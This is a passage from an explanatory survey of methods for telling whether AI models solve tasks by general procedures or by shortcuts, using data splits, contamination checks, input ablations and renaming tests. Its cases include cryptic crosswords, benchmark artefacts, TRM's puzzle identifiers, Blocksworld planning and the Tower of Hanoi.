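On the *Guardian* clues, unfamiliar first letters can explain only a small part of T5's total drop across the three splits. Its score fell 13.1 points from the random split to the answer-disjoint split, and only 2.1 more when the split also separated answers by their first two letters. Those 2.1 points were still about two-thirds of its remaining score, and they have two possible causes. T5 could no longer use other forms of the same word, and it may have avoided answers whose first two letters were new to it. Researchers could separate the two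 causes by grouping answers by dictionary root instead of first letters.

### What practice on simpler tasks adds

Rozner and colleagues also tried to teach T5 the parts of the task before the whole, an approach known as curriculum learning. Their best curriculum had two exercises, both made from American crosswords. In one, T5 answered a plain definition, such as "flower part (5)" for PETAL. In the other, the input also contained the scrambled answer, as in "etalp flower part (5)". T5 then trained on cryptic clues, returning occasionally to the exercises so that it would not forget them.

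T5-base scored 21.8% on the random split of the *Guardian* clues with the curriculum and 16.3% without it. On the word-initial disjoint split, it scored 6.5% with the curriculum and 1.1% without it, and the higher score was close to the 7.3% of Deits's solver. Rozner and colleagues then trained T5-Large on Cryptonite, first without the curriculum, to replicate the earlier result, and then with it.

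| Cryptonite split | Without curriculum | With curriculum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Answer-disjoint | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Word-initial disjoint | 4.9% | 12.8% |

The exercises nearly doubled T5's score on new answers, but the improvement didn't show on the random split because T5 could already solve so many of those clues from remembered answers. A researcher who used only the random split would have concluded that the exercises were useless. The 19.9% is more than twice what Deits's solver scored on Cryptonite's answer-disjoint split.

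The reason the exercises helped is less clear. The American crosswords have about 250,000 different answers, and Rozner and colleagues do not describe removing the answers to the cryptic test clues. So before the test, T5 probably saw plain definitions of many of the test answers and practised producing them. Rozner and colleagues note that the exercises partly make up for the separation of training and test answers. To that extent, the gain supports the objection that disjoint splits give a model false expectations about which answers can occur.

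Another of their comparisons suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They measured T5's accuracy on anagram clues in the random split after different curricula. It solved 13.7% with no exercises, 14.4% after practising only plain definitions, and 24.0% when the curriculum also included scrambled answers. The last two curricula drew on the same American clues and lasted for the same number of training steps, so T5 had similar exposure to the answers in both. The extra 9.6 points therefore probably come from practice with rearranged letters. Whether that skill carries over to new answers is uncertain, because this comparison used only the random split.

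### Why publication dates replace splits

All these splits control which clues researchers use for fine-tuning, but not the text a model was trained on before that. Modern language models train on vast amounts of text from the web, where *The Guardian* publishes its crosswords. That text may include clues from both the training and test sets, however carefully a researcher separates them. Researchers call the presence of test problems, or near copies of them, in a model's training data contamination.

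Sadallah and colleagues gave ChatGPT three example clues in its instructions and did no fine-tuning. It solved 8.9% of the test clues from the random split and, with slightly different instructions, 9.5% of those from the word-initial disjoint split, which they did not consider a substantial difference. Deits's solver also scores the same on both splits, because it never learned from any clues. ChatGPT's similar scores don't show that it hadn't memorised clues, since it would score about the same on both splits if it had memorised about as many from each test set. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, likewise treat the difference between the splits as irrelevant to models that they don't train.

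The usual replacement is to test the model on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Saha and colleagues collected 444 cryptic clues that appeared after 20 May 2024, checked them against 665,497 older clues and removed two duplicates. Their models did about as well on the new *Guardian* clues as on the old ones.

Testing a model on clues published after its training rules out less overlap than an answer-disjoint split does. The new clues cannot have been in the training data, but older clues to the same answers may well have been. A check for duplicates would not catch a new paraphrase of the old clue for MEDITATE. In this respect, a test of new clues resembles a random split, on which T5 did well. Researchers could compare new clues whose answers are common in old crosswords with new clues whose answers have never appeared in one, though the second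 group would be small.

New problems may also be harder or easier than old ones. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, collected 254 puzzles published on a puzzle website after the cutoffs of six of the nine models they tested. They call this check useful but not decisive, partly because it cannot separate the effect of training on a puzzle from a change in difficulty over time.

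A control can help here too. Chatterjee compared 13 *Times* puzzles from before the January 2026 cutoff of the model Claude Fable 5 with three from after it. Claude solved 78.5% of the older clues and 83.9% of the newer ones on a first attempt without crossing letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff came before all 16 puzzles, rose from 69.4% to 75.9%, which suggests that the newer puzzles were easier. The same calculation as before gives Claude's advantage on puzzles that it could have seen in training:

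(78.5 − 83.9) − (69.4 − 75.9) = 1.1 percentage points

The newer puzzles had only 87 clues. If the four scores were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about seven points. The result therefore rules out an advantage near T5's 48.67 points, but not an advantage of five or ten points.

Deits's solver has no training cutoff, so it could serve as the control for any model. But at roughly 8% accuracy, it would solve only about seven of those 87 clues, too few to show whether the puzzles had become easier. Showing that would require a much larger set of new clues.

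## Removing parts of the input

In an input ablation, researchers remove part of each problem, rather than changing the training set, to see whether a system's score depends on that part. A fall in the score doesn't always mean that the system took a shortcut, because losing useful information makes a problem harder for any solver. A crossword solver has good reason to use the length of an answer, so it should do worse without it. On a test about photographs, a model should do no better than chance once the photographs are removed. But renumbering the problems should not change the score.

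### The length of the answer

Efrat and colleagues repeated their Cryptonite experiment without the enumerations.

| System | With enumeration | Without enumeration | Share of score lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5-Large | 7.64% | 4.90% | 36% |
| Deits's solver | 8.58% | 3.58% | 58% |

T5's loss might suggest that it had been guessing plausible words of the right length instead of working out the answers. But Deits's solver lost even more, about 1,300 correct answers compared with T5's 700, and its rules are a general procedure for the clues they cover. It uses the length to discard candidates. For any answer of the right length,

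P(answer | clue, length) = P(answer | clue) / P(length | clue)

The denominator is the total probability of all candidates with that length. If a solver has ten equally likely candidates and four have the right length, knowing the length raises its chance of choosing the correct one from 10% to 25%. People who solve crosswords use the length in the same way, and newspapers print it beside every clue. It is part of the puzzle rather than an accidental regularity of Cryptonite, so neither drop reveals a shortcut.

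The drop doesn't show that T5 had a general procedure either. In *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, even the nearest-neighbour lookup benefited from the enumeration, because a marker such as "(4)" gave it one more word to match. With enumerations, 85.3% of the lookup's ten highest-ranked answers had the right length, compared with 13.3% without them. For T5-base, the figures were 48.5% and 16.2%. It got the number of words right much more often, in 97.9% of its outputs with enumerations and 74.1% without. T5-Large's BEEF WELLINGTON also had the right number of words but too many letters.

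Removing the enumeration lowered T5-base's main score on the *Guardian* clues only slightly, from 16.3% to 15.6%. This is largely because the researchers ignored outputs of the wrong length when scoring, so T5 benefited from the answer's length even when its input didn't include it. The table compares results on the random split before and after this filter.

| Result for T5-base | With enumeration | Without enumeration |
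|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answer among ten outputs of any length | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| Correct answer among ten outputs of the right length | 33.9% | 30.0% |
| Highest-ranked output of the right length is correct | 16.3% | 15.6% |

Without the enumeration, T5 lost a third of its score before filtering, close to the 36% that T5-Large lost on Cryptonite, and about a ninth after filtering. A proper ablation therefore has to remove the length information from the scoring as well as from the input. But the filter may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. On a random split, T5 could copy many answers from similar training clues, so it would have relied less on the length.

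The result also depends on whether researchers retrain the network after removing part of the input. A network trained only on clues that end in a number may do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. Repeating the whole experiment, including the fine-tuning, avoids this problem.

Cryptonite also records whether each answer runs across or down the grid. Efrat and colleagues point out that this could help a solver find where a clue divides into definition and wordplay, but they don't report testing this. Setters rely on direction. For example, "rising" can indicate a reversal only when the answer runs down the grid. Using direction would therefore be as legitimate as using the enumeration. A hand-built solver with rules for such indicators could be used to predict which clues direction should help with.

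### Answering without the question

Other ablations remove information needed to do the task as intended. A general procedure should then do no better than chance. If a system still beats chance, the rest of the input probably contains an artefact that hints at the answer. Researchers call this test a partial-input baseline.

Cryptic clues are poorly suited to this test because each half of a clue points to the answer. The WordNet lookup's few successes came from the first and last words alone, but this isn't an artefact, because setters deliberately put definitions there. In other tasks, a solver can't do without certain parts of the input.

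In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to decide this, but Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences and got about 67% right on one standard dataset and 53% on another. Always giving the most common answer would have got about a third right. The people hired to write the sentences had often made a contradiction by using a negative word such as "nobody", and the classifier could learn to associate such words with contradiction.

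Arithmetic word problems had a similar weakness. If Ann has eight apples and gives three to Ben, the answer could be three, five or eight, depending on the question. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) removed the questions from two standard collections, and the best model still solved more than half of the problems. It could do so because problems with similar stories tended to ask for the same calculation.

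The artefact in the RAVEN dataset of matrix puzzles is simple enough to write as a short program. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver has to choose the missing panel from eight answers. The right answer can be found even with the grid removed, because the program that generated the puzzles made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black square, the wrong ones might include a small black square, a large grey square and a large black circle. Most of the answers are then large, most are black and most are square, so taking the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer.

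Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, found that networks could exploit this to score far above chance from the eight answers alone. They repaired the dataset by giving three attributes two values each and using all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as the answers. Each value occurs in exactly four answers, so a majority vote no longer favours any of them. On the repaired puzzles, networks that saw only the answers scored close to chance, which is one in eight.

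### Artefacts in current benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions where random guessing would score 10%. On MMMU-Pro, where each question is about an image and has ten options, it scored 51% without the image or the question.

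Language models may have introduced some of these artefacts. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to an older test, and these may differ in style from options written by people. Researchers can also miss an artefact if they only prompt a model without training it on the reduced input. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, less than it scored after training on them.

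Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks that test understanding of pictures and video. They gave the remaining text to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without mentioning that anything was missing. The models often described pictures that did not exist and based their answers on them. The researchers summarise the effect as a ratio:

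mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. Medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range.

The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat because it makes no allowance for chance. Suppose that a model gets 50% right with images on a test with four options per question, and 25% without. Its mirage score is 50%, although it did no better without images than random guessing. Subtracting the chance rate *c* from both accuracies corrects this:

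corrected score = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*)

In the example, this gives zero. The correction makes less difference on a test with ten options, such as MMMU-Pro. The 51% obtained there from the options alone is independent evidence of an artefact.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading models that were given the scans, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This is strong evidence that much of the benchmark can be answered without looking at an X-ray. Some of the model's success may come from information a doctor could also use, rather than from artefacts, such as a description of the patient in the question or how common each diagnosis is. But the score on such a benchmark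 doesn't measure how well a model reads an X-ray.

The wording of the instructions also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. Benchmark makers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

Some benchmarks pass this test. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess* (2026), accuracy on the basic version of each question fell by 34 to 61 percentage points when the researchers removed the image, and no type of question remained easy to answer from the text alone. They ran this check only on open-weight models, so a proprietary model might still use hints in the text that these models did not. *Jako Tako or Fluent* (2026) includes both kinds of check in a Polish benchmark by running models once without the images and once without the questions.

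Results are harder to interpret when only part of an image is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Deleting a random 75% of the image tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the picture in the model, lowered accuracy by only about 3%. The paper uses this result to question whether the benchmark depends on vision. But the remaining quarter of the tokens come from all over the picture and may be enough to recognise a dog or a car. A better test would be to remove all the image tokens and compare the score with the 50% expected from guessing.

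### When a model can reconstruct what is missing

A model may score above chance by working out the missing part of the input from what remains, rather than by exploiting an artefact. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might use the fact that the other three are hard to dispose of to infer that the question is about recycling, and then answer it. In that case it would have used much of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

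Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, investigated how often this happens. They gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. They then read 180 of the reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) that three of the models produced on the science questions. In some traces, the model relied on a superficial cue, for example picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the question.

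When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. This suggests that guessing the question helped, though the models may also have seen some of the questions in training. A trace also may not describe how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked, among other things, that the traces mentioned hints planted in the options, but they treat the traces only as soft evidence.

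The researchers also show how to repair a flawed question. One such question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, the car engine, from the options alone because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer pick the right answer without the question. As in the matrix puzzles, the repair stops the right answer from standing out from the wrong ones.

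A partial-input baseline is better evidence about a benchmark than about how a particular model solves it, because even a real artefact shows only that a shortcut is available. A model may use the shortcut when the image or question is missing but do the task properly when it has the full input. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, most models did far better on the school and college tests with the questions than without them, so they can't have relied on the options alone.

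### A puzzle label that decides the score

An experiment on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) produced a result that looks much like a crossword solver failing whenever a newspaper renumbers its clues. Such a failure would suggest that the solver was looking up stored answers by number.

TRM solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark created in 2019. Each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new input. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM, a network of only 7 million parameters, solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. It repeatedly revises a draft of the output grid. It receives the input grid and an identifier, a label specific to that puzzle.

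*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a publicly released copy of the trained model on the same 400 puzzles, changing only the identifiers.

| Identifier | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| Correct | 40.00% |
| The same blank identifier for every puzzle | 0.00% |
| A random wrong identifier | 0.00% |

TRM's identifier is related to a puzzle's content because of how the model learns it. A label without that connection shouldn't affect whether a general procedure can solve the puzzle.

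ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains how HRM, the model on which TRM builds, receives its input and learns from demonstrations. HRM receives only a single input grid and an identifier, whereas most solvers receive all of a puzzle's demonstrations together with the new input. It learns from the demonstrations during training, with each pair of grids as a separate example. The training data include the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, but not the test outputs the model must later produce.

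For each identifier, the model stores a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network that all the puzzles share. In symbols, if *D*<sub>i</sub> is the set of demonstrations for puzzle *i*, *e*<sub>i</sub> its embedding and *f* the shared network, training tries to minimise the total error

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>(x, y) in D<sub>i</sub></sub> error(*f*(*x*, *e*<sub>i</sub>), *y*)

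The model then answers a new input *x*′ for that puzzle by computing *f*(*x*′, *e*<sub>i</sub>). According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), which describes the same method, the demonstrations can affect the answer only through the embedding.

A blank identifier therefore has the same effect as hiding the demonstrations from an ordinary solver. No solver could reliably solve a puzzle without them, because the input grid alone is compatible with many rules. The fall to zero shows that TRM depends on its embeddings, but it doesn't show whether they hold memorised answers or rules.

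Roye-Azar and colleagues remark that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers, meaning the identifiers in the benchmark's training set. The model must still have trained on both sets of identifiers, because otherwise it would have had no useful embeddings for the evaluation puzzles.

### Memorised answers or stored rules

TRM cannot simply have memorised the test outputs because, with perhaps a few exceptions, they were not in its training data. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found a puzzle that appears in both the training and evaluation sets under different identifiers. But isolated duplicates could account for very little of a 40% score.

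TRM has plenty of room to memorise. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, counted 875,617 embeddings in the model, because each rotated, reflected or recoloured version of a puzzle has its own. At 512 numbers each, the embeddings contain about 448 million parameters, about 66 times as many as the network itself. TRM is usually described as having 7 million parameters, which leaves out more than 98% of the parameters it learns.

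Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps distinguish rules from memorised answers. They took related models trained on ARC-AGI-1, froze the shared network, and trained only new embeddings, using the demonstrations of 233 unfamiliar puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The model solved 19.7% of these puzzles with the standard design and 39.7% with a redesigned embedding table, in which all versions of a puzzle share one set of 512 trainable numbers. Because the network was frozen and the demonstrations do not contain the test outputs, the new embedding must have made the network apply a suitable rule to an unseen input in the puzzles it solved.

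Deliège and colleagues obtained similar evidence from VARC, a model that treats the grids as images. When they trained only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, VARC solved 17.2% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts per puzzle. They also made simple puzzles with 15 known rules, such as moving an object one cell to the left. Using the embedding alone, a simple linear classifier correctly identified the rule for all 150 new puzzles.

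These embeddings represent only a limited range of rules. In another set of puzzles, each rule moved an object a set distance horizontally and vertically. After training on some of the moves, the model could often find an embedding for a new move between them, but not for one beyond them. It had learned to move an object one cell and three cells to the right, but the researchers found no way to combine the two into a move of four cells, which a hand-written program could make with only a different number.

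A model can store a puzzle's rule outside the embedding. VARC's original method trains the embedding and the rest of the network together for each new puzzle. Deliège and colleagues found that they could leave the embedding at random values with little loss of accuracy, because the network itself had adapted to the puzzle. Ablating VARC's labels would therefore give a reassuring result, while the same experiment on TRM gives zero accuracy. Yet both models learn each rule by training on that puzzle's demonstrations and store it in different places.

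The evidence thus favours stored rules over memorised answers, but rules for particular puzzles are not a general procedure. ARC Prize notes that HRM can't use an identifier it hasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it only on the evaluation puzzles, without the usual 560 others, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of its success therefore came from learning the evaluation puzzles themselves rather than from skills learned on other puzzles.

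The system is more general if it includes the training process as well as the finished network. ARC Prize ran HRM's whole process, including training, on 100 puzzles hidden from its developers, and it solved 32%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as fitting a network's weights to encode a program that solves the task. On that description, the training process finds the rule and the finished network applies it.

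A further experiment could test the stored-rule explanation directly by checking whether TRM, when given another puzzle's identifier, applies that puzzle's rule to the current grid. Roye-Azar and colleagues scored the outputs under random identifiers only against the correct answer to each puzzle. If the identifier for a reflection puzzle made TRM reflect an unrelated grid, the model would have to be storing a rule for that identifier. Programmers have already coded the rules of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles by hand, so those programs could compute the expected outputs.

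The table lists the result to expect from a general procedure after each kind of removal.

| What researchers remove | Expected result | What a different result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as the enumeration | The score falls, as a hand-built solver's does | If it doesn't fall, the system ignores the information or still benefits from it, for example through the scoring |
| A part that the task requires, such as the question or image | The score falls to chance | If it stays above chance, the rest of the input contains an artefact or lets the system work out the missing part |
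| A label unrelated to the content, such as a clue's number | The score stays the same | If it falls, the system may be using the label to look up something it has stored |
| A label through which the system receives the demonstrations, as in TRM | The score falls to about zero | If it doesn't, information about the rule reaches the system in another way |

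## Changing the problem in ways the rules predict

An input ablation removes part of a problem. Researchers can also change a problem while keeping it complete, and use the rules of the task to predict the effect. For example, they can replace "earth" with "heart" or "soil" in the clue for HATER.

Write *f*(*x*) for a system's answer to problem *x*, and *g* for a change that is irrelevant under the rules. A general procedure then satisfies

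*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every problem it covers. A shortcut may satisfy this too, if the change happens to leave alone the regularity it depends on.

### Swapping a name in an anagram clue

In *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, Rozner and colleagues made both kinds of change to anagram clues. Their example is "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)", where the letters of "Bret" rearrange to BERT, a language model. They used a list of 18,000 first names to find clues whose wordplay was an anagram of a first name, since swapping one name for another leaves a clue grammatical. They scrambled the name in one test set, so that "Bret" became "Treb", and replaced it with a different name of the same length, such as "John", in the other.

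An anagram rule depends only on which letters are present. It gives the same output for "Treb" as for "Bret", but it can never make BERT out of "John", even though "a language model" still defines BERT. Scrambling the letters would therefore not change the score of a solver that followed the rule, while replacing the name would reduce it to zero. A solver that used only the definition would keep its score in both cases.

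| Name in the clue | T5 gives the original answer | Letters shared by the name and T5's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 33.3% | 51.2% |
| Scrambled | 25.2% | 51.0% |
| Different name | 7.0% | 31.4% |

T5's score fell by about a quarter after a change that should not have affected it. After another change that should have reduced the score to zero, T5 still scored 7.0%, about a fifth of its original score. Those remaining correct answers must come from something other than the letters, such as the definition or a remembered clue.

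Memory might also explain some of the losses. If "Bret" had appeared in a training clue for BERT, removing the word would hurt T5's performance even if the model had never rearranged letters. But scrambling also removes the word, and T5 still did far better with the scrambled name than with a different one. Most of that 18-point gap probably comes from keeping the original letters, though a real name like "John" may also have prompted other answers that T5 had learned to associate with it.

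The letter overlap supports this reading. It stayed at 51% after the scrambling, although T5 solved fewer clues, so T5's answers still drew on the letters about as much as before. With a different name, the overlap fell to 31.4%, whereas a solver that followed the rule would have kept it high by building its answers from the new letters. T5 seems to have used the letters mainly when they agreed with the definition, which is only part of what the wordplay requires. Rozner and colleagues don't report how much overlap would occur by chance, since English words share common letters, so the 31.4% may not reflect any use of the new name.

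### How a planner solves a block-stacking problem

The anagram rule covers one type of clue, but in planning a few rules cover the whole task, and hand-built solvers apply them reliably. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a four-block problem in which red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red.

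A classical planner represents each state as a list of facts, such as "red is on blue", "red is clear" and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the planner can use the action, and effects, which add or delete facts. Picking up orange requires that orange is on the table, that orange is clear and that the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds "the hand holds orange".

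The simplest way to find a plan is breadth-first search. At the start only two actions are possible, unstacking red or unstacking yellow. The planner works out the state each would produce, then every state it can reach from those, skipping any it has already found. Once the hand holds yellow, it can put the block on the table, on red or back on orange. The planner continues until it finds a state that includes "orange is on red", which first happens after four actions. It has already checked all shorter sequences of actions, so no shorter plan exists.

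Four blocks allow only 125 states, including those in which the hand holds a block, but ten blocks can form more than 58 million arrangements. Practical planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to search next. One heuristic ignores that actions can make facts false. In the example, the hand still counts as empty after taking yellow, so it can pick up orange at once, and the heuristic estimates three actions instead of four.

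Such estimates can be rough and still useful. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.931 between one such heuristic and the length of the shortest plan, across three types of planning problem. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) introduces Fast Downward, a planner that uses a different heuristic. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) describes LAMA, a common baseline in comparisons with language models, as combining several heuristics.

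### Why renaming leaves the search unchanged

PlanBench also contains a disguised version of these problems, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions, facts and blocks with misleading words. For example, "clear" becomes "province", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and "on" becomes "craves". The table gives the shortest plan for the four-block problem in both versions.

| Original | Disguised |
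|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object d from object c |
| Put down yellow | Succumb object d |
| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome object c from object a |

The prompt spells out what each disguised action requires and what it changes, so it contains everything needed to solve the problem. A planner never uses the meaning of a name. It only checks whether the required facts are on the current list. Every state of the original problem corresponds to exactly one state of the disguised problem, with the same actions open to it, so the search has the same shape. If σ is the renaming, the planner's answer to the renamed problem is its old answer with the names changed:

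*f*(σ(*x*)) = σ(*f*(*x*))

A program that breaks ties alphabetically might pick a different plan of the same length, but the set of valid plans stays the same.

### Language models on renamed problems

Early results were very poor. On PlanBench's main set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the originals, 4.3% of the versions with misleading words, and 2% of the versions with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had more likely solved the originals by pattern matching than by reasoning.

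In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) tested o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The model solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. Fast Downward solved every problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each. The same paper reports that giving GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary names raised its score on the disguised problems to only 10%. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly.

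That conclusion no longer holds for newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had as many as 477 blocks. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes for each problem. The results below come from a later revision of the paper, which includes models from 2026.

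| System | Standard names | Random names | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the standard problems than either, and nearly as many as Scorpion Maidu when all the names were random strings. Its drop of 14 problems is small enough that chance may explain part of it, since Gemini solved four more problems in the Transport domain after the renaming than before. Chance cannot explain the much larger drops of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

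Recognising familiar puzzles through the disguise does not seem to explain Gemini's good scores. Its written reasoning often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. If recognition explained the scores, Gemini should have lost much more in the domains it did not recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer disguised problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

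Gemini's reasoning also gives some idea of its method. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This is a general procedure for that domain, whether Gemini worked it out or learned it from a text about the puzzle. It works for any solvable Blocksworld problem and needs at most four actions per block, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

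### What a drop after renaming means

A model with a general procedure can still lose points on renamed problems, because it has to keep looking up what "feast" or a random string does and can make a mistake each time. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The renaming had made the procedure take more work to carry out. It adds no work for a planner, so the planner's score is the right standard for whether the problem itself has changed, but not for how easily a model can read it.

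Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems that breadth-first search had solved and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Replacing the names didn't change the shortest plan for any problem, so the problems became harder to read but no harder to solve. The drop is only from 27 problems solved to 16, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

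*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps action names meaningful on the grounds that disguising them would test symbol manipulation rather than the planning in natural language that the claims concern. This is a fair reason not to use renaming to judge a travel-planning assistant, which will never have to handle verbs with the wrong meanings. It is a weaker reason when testing whether a model follows the rules it is given, because meaningful names let the model rely on what it already knows about blocks and trucks.

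A good test also includes changes that make a problem impossible. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding one condition to each goal. o1-preview correctly called 27% of them impossible, gave a full but unworkable plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. With random names, it recognised 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. A four-block problem has 125 states, and breadth-first search can prove that no plan exists by checking them all and finding none that satisfies the goal.

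### Enlarging the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers can also make the problem bigger while keeping the same rules and names. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

One procedure works for any number of discs. Move all but the largest disc to the middle peg, move the largest to the third peg, and then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller discs is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the solver applies the procedure again until it has only a single disc to move. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

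*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

and therefore *M*(*n*) = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. This comes to 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program of a few lines solves them all.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

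### Whether the models ran out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. It points out that a full list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 discs. Some models had stopped early, with the explanation that the answer would otherwise be too long.

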